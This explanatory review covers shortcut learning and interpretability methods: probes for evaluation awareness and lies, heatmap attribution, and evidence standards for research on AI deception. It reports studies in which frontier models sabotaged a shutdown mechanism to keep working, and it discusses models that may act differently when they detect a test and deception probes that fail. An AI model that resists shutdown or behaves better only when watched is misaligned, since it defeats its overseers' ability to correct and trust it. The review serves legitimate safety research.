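If a model can tell that it is being tested, it might behave better in safety tests than in ordinary use. Researchers have looked for this "evaluation awareness" by training probes to distinguish benchmark questions from messages users write to chatbots. But many benchmark questions are multiple-choice, so a probe could score well by detecting the format.

In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B four groups of prompts to separate prompt format from evaluation context. Two groups were ordinary benchmark questions and ordinary user requests. For the two groups where format and context conflict, she had another model rewrite user requests as benchmark questions, and she used the opening lines of dialogues from the MuTual benchmark as informal evaluation prompts. She trained a standard probe on the two ordinary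 groups and a second probe on all four, which she calls paired training. The table gives the share of each group that each probe classified as "evaluation".

| Prompts | Intended answer | Standard probe | After paired training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | evaluation | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Opening lines of benchmark dialogues | evaluation | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| User requests | deployment | 0.0% | 0.0% |
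| User requests in benchmark format | deployment | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe followed the format almost perfectly. Prompt length can't explain this, because Devbunova matched prompt lengths in the probe's training data. A formal tone can't explain it either, because the probe classified almost none of the user requests as "evaluation" when she had them rewritten in academic language without the benchmark format.

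The experiment's design doesn't establish Devbunova's conclusion that paired training taught the probe the underlying concept, because the label still coincides with the source of the text. Every deployment prompt, rewritten or not, began as a request in ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations, and every evaluation prompt came from one of four benchmarks. The test examples came from the same sources, so a probe that had learned to recognise ShareGPT's typical topics could get the same scores.

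Devbunova used only the first line of each MuTual dialogue and left out the task that makes it a test, yet the probe classified 100% of these lines as "evaluation". It most likely detected their source. The probe also classified none of the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench as "evaluation", although researchers use both to evaluate safety. This is weaker evidence that the probe relies on the source, since the harmful requests in these benchmarks may look like requests from real users. A better check would be to train the probe on some benchmarks and chat collections and test it on others.

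Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, used Devbunova's prompts to test whether models themselves could tell evaluation from deployment. They measured this with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is easiest to understand as a probability:

AUROC = P(a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one)

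A tied pair counts as half. Suppose two evaluation prompts get scores of 0.9 and 0.6, and two user prompts get 0.7 and 0.2. The evaluation prompt has the higher score in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. A perfect detector gets 1, guessing gets 0.5, and a detector that always ranks the pair in the wrong order gets 0. The AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold for raising an alarm, so a high AUROC doesn't guarantee that a threshold chosen on one dataset will work on another.

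The best model in this test reached only 0.622. Llama 3.1 8B got 0.644 on ordinary transcripts and 0.491 on Devbunova's prompts, so its apparent awareness had mostly been sensitivity to format. Nayan and colleagues still believe that models represent the difference internally, partly because probes trained on another set of questions kept an AUROC of at least 0.98 after rewording. Rewording is a good test of whether a probe depends on particular phrases, but it doesn't change the content of each question, so a probe that relied on differences in content would also pass.

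### Lie detectors and role-play

In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) studied real versions of the lie detector imagined earlier. The probes were trained on the same factual statements after an instruction to be honest and after an instruction to be deceptive. Across 2,000 such probes, the wording of the instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance. The authors take this to mean that the probes capture an intention to deceive, but the same result would also be expected if the probes detect the instructions. With the usual wording, the probe got an AUROC of 0.374 on one set of lies told under pressure, which is worse than guessing.

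von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested earlier probes on role-play. They had three models answer factual questions both as a helpful assistant and as one of 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. This produced 8,916 responses.

They count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says as a helpful assistant, even when the model is playing a character who believes it, because a user sees the same false statement either way. The choice is defensible, but it affects what a failure means. A probe that doesn't flag the claims of a model playing a flat-earther fails this test, but a company that wants to catch deception without flagging harmless fiction might prefer it. Natarajan and colleagues expect AI labs to want this distinction.

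In the simplest test, each answer followed the system prompt that had produced it, and most earlier probes got an AUROC between 0.86 and 0.94 on Llama 3.3 70B. But the system prompt alone was enough to identify the label, since every lie followed a character description and every honest answer followed the assistant prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues therefore placed both answers after the same character description in the shared-persona test. For example, the true answer about the Moon landing was now presented as a conspiracy theorist's reply.

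One earlier probe, which reads the model's activations as it answers "Did you lie?", fell from 0.901 to 0.328. In about two out of three pairs, it ranked the lie as the more honest answer. The same probe got 0.991 when the researchers placed both answers after the assistant prompt, which is also unnatural for one of them, so the unnatural combination of character and answer isn't enough to explain the drop. Another earlier probe, trained on pairs of honest and dishonest answers to the same prompt, barely changed, from 0.906 to 0.901.

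To find out what the failing probes were following, von Klinski and colleagues built three conflict sets, each of which sets truth against one possible confounder:

- **Likelihood.** True answers are usually also the ones a model is more likely to give. Here the model plays a quiz that awards points for wrong answers, and after many rounds the false answer becomes the likelier one.
- **Persona belief.** The system prompt describes a character, Nora, who privately thinks that 7 times 6 is 13, but it doesn't require the answer to agree with her. The true answer contradicts her belief and the false one matches it.
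- **Instruction compliance.** The prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets. The true answer is "(13)", which breaks the formatting rule, and the false one is "[11]", which follows it.

Several earlier probes did well on the first two sets. On the compliance set, all but one scored below chance on Llama, and most scored below 0.2, so they usually ranked the well-formatted wrong answer as the honest one. The exception scored 0.956 on compliance but 0.000 on persona belief, so it didn't work as a lie detector. On the other two models, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B, a few earlier probes passed the compliance test.

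Von Klinski and colleagues then trained their own probe on simple facts, including questions with an instruction to give the wrong answer. For example, if the model is asked whether oxygen has the symbol O and told to answer "No", the honest answer, "Yes", disobeys the instruction. On Llama, the new probe scored 1.000 on all three conflict sets. Like BERT's perfect score on HANS, this shows little more than that the training worked, because the researchers had designed the training data to separate truth from these confounders. The probe's score of 0.976 on the shared-persona test is better evidence, since it had not trained on the characters. A nearly identical probe trained without the disobedient answers scored 0.885 on that test.

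The new probe's reliability varied. On Gemma 3, its shared-persona score was 0.900, but only 0.693 for one character, a wizard from the Harry Potter books.

On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all three conflict tests, with scores of 1.000, 1.000 and 0.990, but scored 0.171 on the shared-persona test. Anyone who had run only the conflict tests could have concluded that the probe detects lies. Something other than the three suspected confounders probably caused the low score, and von Klinski and colleagues do not know what. The main limit of conflict tests is that they can rule out only shortcuts that somebody has thought of.

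## Inspecting which features the model uses

A researcher with no particular shortcut in mind can start from the model's answer and work back to the parts of the input that produced it. Attribution methods do this by scoring how much each part of the input contributed to the output. With images, researchers usually draw the scores as a heatmap.

### Tracing an answer back to the pixels

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, used a method called layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). It treats the model's output score as a quantity to divide among the pixels. Starting at the output, each neuron passes its share of the score, called its relevance, back to the neurons that fed into it:

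R_i = Σ_j ( z_ij / Σ_k z_kj ) × R_j

Here R_j is the relevance of neuron j, and z_ij is how much neuron i in the layer below contributed to it. If a neuron has a relevance of 6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, the inputs receive relevances of 4 and 2. Each step preserves the total, so the pixel scores add up to the model's output. Many other ways of dividing the output would also add up to the same total, so a heatmap still needs a separate test.

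Lapuschkin and colleagues compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs showing 20 kinds of object. One was a deep neural network pretrained on ImageNet, a much larger collection. The other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises small visual patterns in fixed regions of the image. They were almost equally good at finding horses, with average precision of 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier.

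The network's heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider, while the other classifier's highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a tag naming their source. Nobody had reported the tags, although the benchmark was almost a decade old.

To test the explanation, the researchers edited the pictures. When they cut the tag out of a horse photograph, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's prediction hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, the Fisher vector classifier classified it as a horse. These edits are conflict cases like those in HANS, except that the researchers used the heatmap to choose which cue to test.

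The same classifier recognised boats mainly by the water below them, and it labelled a shipwreck on land "aeroplane". Lapuschkin and colleagues think the classifier's fixed regions made it easy to learn cues that always appear in the same place. The network had an advantage because it had already learned about many animals and objects from ImageNet.

### Sorting heatmaps over a whole dataset

Checking heatmaps one by one is slow, and a person may miss a pattern that appears in only some of them. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which groups similar heatmaps:

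1. Compute a heatmap for each image in a class.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to the same size, such as 20 by 20 cells.
3. Link each heatmap to the ones most like it, and look for groups with many links inside them and few between them.
4. Estimate the number of groups from the eigenvalues of the graph Laplacian, a matrix that describes the links. If the heatmaps form four completely separate groups, four eigenvalues are zero. Real groups overlap slightly, so the researcher looks for a few values near zero followed by a jump.
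5. Inspect examples from each group.

SpRAy found that the Fisher vector classifier recognised horses in four ways. One relied on the horse and rider, another on hurdles and other signs of show jumping, and two on the source tag, one in upright photographs and the other in wide ones. Grouping the photographs themselves did not separate the tagged ones from the rest, probably because the tag covers so few pixels.

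SpRAy also exposed a shortcut in the neural network, which had looked sound until then. The network accepts only square images, so the researchers had padded the photographs by repeating the pixels at their edges. In photographs of planes in flight, this often added solid blue bands above and below the picture. One group of aeroplane heatmaps highlighted those bands. The researchers had missed this when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand.

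Replacing the padding in pictures of aeroplanes with random noise lowered the network's "aeroplane" score, and adding sky-blue padding to pictures of other things raised it. The network still relied mainly on the aeroplanes themselves, so the padding was only a partial shortcut.

Lapuschkin and colleagues also studied a network that played the Atari game Pinball better than people do. Its heatmaps showed no relevance for the flippers, because it scored by nudging the table so that the ball crossed a switch repeatedly. A real pinball machine would end the turn after a few hard nudges. But the network had learned the intended rule if that rule is to score as many points as the software allows.

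### Foundation models and text classifiers

A shortcut in a foundation model, a general-purpose model, can spread to the many models people build on it. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) trained a COVID-19 detector on top of PubMedCLIP, a foundation model for medical images. The detector's accuracy, averaged over the positive and negative classes, was 88.6%. It classified every scan from one source correctly, but that source had no COVID-19 cases. On the other source, which had both positive and negative scans, its accuracy was 75.2%, and it wrongly diagnosed COVID-19 in 40% of the negative scans.

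To find the cause, they used BiLRP, a version of LRP that explains why a model represents two images as similar. It scores pairs of features, one from each image. For two scans of COVID-19 patients, the highest-scoring pairs were pieces of text printed on the scans. PubMedCLIP had no diagnosis to learn from, so its reliance on printed text came from its general training, and any classifier built on it could inherit that reliance.

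Kauffmann and colleagues found a similar tendency in CLIP, a general-purpose model that matches images with text. CLIP represented two photographs of garbage trucks as similar partly because both had a logo in the corner. Adding a logo to every truck picture cut the accuracy of a classifier built on CLIP from 85.0% to 80.5%. The drop was modest, so the classifier must also have used features of the trucks.

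*UNMASK* automates the search for shortcuts in text classifiers. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes patterns as short pieces of code that can be run on every example. The pipeline keeps patterns that predict a label in two separate parts of the data. GPT-4o then rewrites examples to remove a pattern without changing the correct answer, and the pipeline measures whether the classifier's probability for the associated label falls.

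Ten patterns in MNLI passed the statistical stage. The edits indicated that BERT relied on nine of them and RoBERTa on six. Neither model relied on the combination of "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, although that combination had an odds ratio of 10 with its label in the data.

UNMASK also tested sentiment classifiers as a check. The statistical stage flagged words that express approval or disapproval, and the edits showed that the classifier depended on none of the 13 patterns with enough examples to test. This is reassuring, because a method that found a shortcut everywhere would be useless. The method's main limit is that it can find only patterns that can be written as a line of code, which excludes many differences of topic and style. The edits can also change more than the intended pattern, and when several patterns occur together, the pipeline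 removes them all at once. The measured effect is therefore an upper bound on what any one pattern contributes.

### When the user does not know what to look for

Heatmaps famously exposed the horse tag, but one success doesn't show how often they work. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using models whose shortcuts they had planted. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a background blur to the training images of one class. They counted a model as flawed if adding the artifact to other images made it choose that class more than 85% of the time, and as clean if the figure was below 10%.

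The study tested three kinds of explanation. Feature attribution produces heatmaps. Concept activation measures how much an answer depends on a user-defined concept, such as "hospital tag". Training-point ranking lists the training examples that most influenced an answer.

Heatmaps highlighted the tag fairly well when the researchers knew to look for it. On hand X-rays, the flawed model's heatmaps had a similarity of 0.65 to 0.81 to an ideal heatmap of only the tag, where 1 means identical. But the clean model's heatmaps scored 0.46 to 0.61, even though that model ignored the tag. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that a model uses it unless someone also removes the tag and checks whether the answer changes, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did. The blur was hard to detect even for someone who knew about it.

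Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. The table shows their median answers on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some participants had received a warning about possible artifacts.

| Explanation shown | Clean model, no warning | Flawed model, no warning | Clean model, warning | Flawed model, warning |
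|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, no group clearly rejected the flawed model. Heatmaps lowered the median from 4 to 3, which suggests they made people hesitate. With a warning, only the group using concept activation rejected it, and that method requires the user to name the artifact in advance.

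Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations contain more information than these results suggest. They first showed that the similarity measure is hard to interpret. In a toy example, heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.965 and perfect heatmaps scored 1.000. Instead, they trained 100 flawed and 100 clean models for each artifact, then trained a classifier to tell from a single explanation which kind of model it came from.

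On models it had not seen, the classifier was right 80% of the time using heatmaps when the artifact was a small square, and 72% when it was noise over the whole image. With lists of influential training examples, it was right 89% and 80% of the time. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Cardozo and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps and lists often contain the information but people can't see it.

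That conclusion is sound, but it doesn't solve the problem of an engineer inspecting a single model for an unknown artifact. The classifier learned from models already labelled as flawed or clean, all with the same artifact, and the engineer has no such examples. SpRAy may be more useful here because it needs no labelled models, and it did find the padding that people had overlooked. Adebayo and colleagues tested neither SpRAy nor LRP, so their results don't show how often SpRAy would find such artifacts.

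### Information that a model contains but does not use

A probe can also find information that the model doesn't use to produce its answer. Suppose a model solves arithmetic problems written in English or French. A probe could probably identify the language from the model's activations, even if the model computes every sum in the same way. The probe's accuracy shows that the information is present, but showing that the model uses it requires other evidence.

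Some of the information may not come from training. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests and some passed by chance.

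The paper repeats the probing experiment on a version of BERT with random weights. A probe on its activations could still predict the sentiment of film reviews better than chance, although the network had learned nothing about sentiment. Even a random network turns different words into different activations, so the probe can learn which ones are associated with positive reviews.

To measure how much of a probe's success depends on what the model learned, researchers can run the same analysis on networks with the same design but random weights and compare the results. If the trained network scores higher than each of 20 random ones, the p-value is 1/21, or just under 0.05. Hewitt and Liang's control tasks instead randomise the labels, which shows how much a probe can memorise.

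To find out whether the model uses the information, a researcher has to intervene, for instance by removing it from the activations and checking whether the answer changes as predicted. This test can still mislead, because large networks often have several routes to the same answer. Suppose either of two components, A and B, is enough to produce an answer. Removing only A or only B changes nothing, so a researcher who tests them separately may conclude that neither matters. Another might remove both, put A back, see the answer return and conclude that A is the mechanism, even though putting B back would also have restored the answer.

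*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this overdetermination and recommends reporting all the explanations that fit, not just the first one found. Some intervention-based methods have also produced explanations for random networks, so they need the random-network control too.

### Matching safety claims to their evidence

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply similar standards to research on whether models deceive, scheme or try to preserve themselves. They distinguish three levels of evidence by the claims each supports.

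**Behavioural evidence** shows what a model does. It supports claims such as "in this setting, judged in this way, the model makes false statements in 10% of its answers".

**Functional evidence** shows what the behaviour causes. The researcher has to show that the false statements reliably mislead people in realistic use, which normally requires testing on people.

**Causal-mechanistic evidence** shows why the behaviour occurs. It requires interventions and tests of other explanations. The cause can be something inside the model, a training signal, or the wording of a prompt.

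A study can identify a narrow cause without showing any harm to users, so studies don't have to establish the levels in order. Gupta and colleagues complain that researchers often have behavioural evidence but describe it in words such as "intends", which imply causal evidence.

Even behavioural evidence can be fragile. One study rescored the same model responses with different AI judges and scoring thresholds, and the share counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. The study also audited DeceptionBench, a test of deception whose creators reported 97.1% agreement with human raters, and found that 18% of its scenario prompts lacked the facts needed to tell whether an answer was deceptive.

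Gupta and colleagues also stress-tested two published deception probes. Some prompts asked the model for sarcasm, deliberately wrong answers as a game, or a translation of someone else's deceptive line. Others had it play a medieval peasant who knows no modern science. Gupta and colleagues labelled all of these responses honest, but the probes often flagged them as deceptive. Von Klinski and colleagues counted false statements made in character as lies, so they would score a probe that flags the peasant as correct, while Gupta and colleagues would score it as wrong.

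The direction in a model's activations that best predicts a behaviour is often not the one that best changes it. If shifting the activations along a probe's direction has no effect on the behaviour, the probe may still help detect it, but the probe's developers have less reason to claim they have found its cause.

### The case of shutdown resistance

*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* reports more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Each model had a simple task, and a mechanism in its environment was going to shut it down before it finished. Several leading models of 2025, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged the mechanism and continued the task.

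In a follow-up cited by Gupta and colleagues, Rajamanoharan and Nanda found that much of the models' resistance to shutdown came from ambiguous instructions and the incentive to finish the task, rather than a desire to survive. The prompt included instructions to complete a set of problems and to allow the shutdown, but it was unclear which mattered more. When the prompt was changed to state that allowing the shutdown took priority, the resistance disappeared in the models they tested.

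At the behavioural level, the finding stands because the sabotage happened. Changing the prompt gives causal evidence about one factor, the clarity of the instructions. It doesn't prove that the models have no drive to preserve themselves, but it means that this experiment is poor evidence for one. The original paper's title attributes the behaviour to unfinished tasks, so the mistake is mostly in how people read the result. A model that disables its off switch to finish some arithmetic is still a safety problem, though clearer instructions are a more plausible fix for that than for a drive to survive.

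### The objection from precaution

Demanding strong evidence can be dangerous when the possible harm is very large. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that calls for more evidence delayed the regulation of tobacco, fossil fuels and ozone-depleting chemicals long after the harm was apparent. Risks such as deception by AI are new and hard to measure, so strict standards could lead people to neglect them.

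They reply that their standards apply to what researchers claim, not to what precautions people take. Behavioural evidence alone can justify monitoring, incident reporting and outside evaluation, and researchers can recommend these steps while saying that they don't know why the behaviour occurs. Overclaiming can also divert effort from real weaknesses and make people less willing to believe the next warning. Bowman made the same point about understating what models can do.

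The reply works well for easy precautions but is less complete for burdensome ones. Gupta and colleagues suggest that functional evidence strengthens the case for restricting a model's release, and collecting that evidence may take longer than a developer is willing to wait. However, they allow the threshold to depend on the relative harm of a false alarm and a missed danger. A developer could therefore reasonably delay the release of a model that sabotages its own shutdown in tests before anyone has established the cause.
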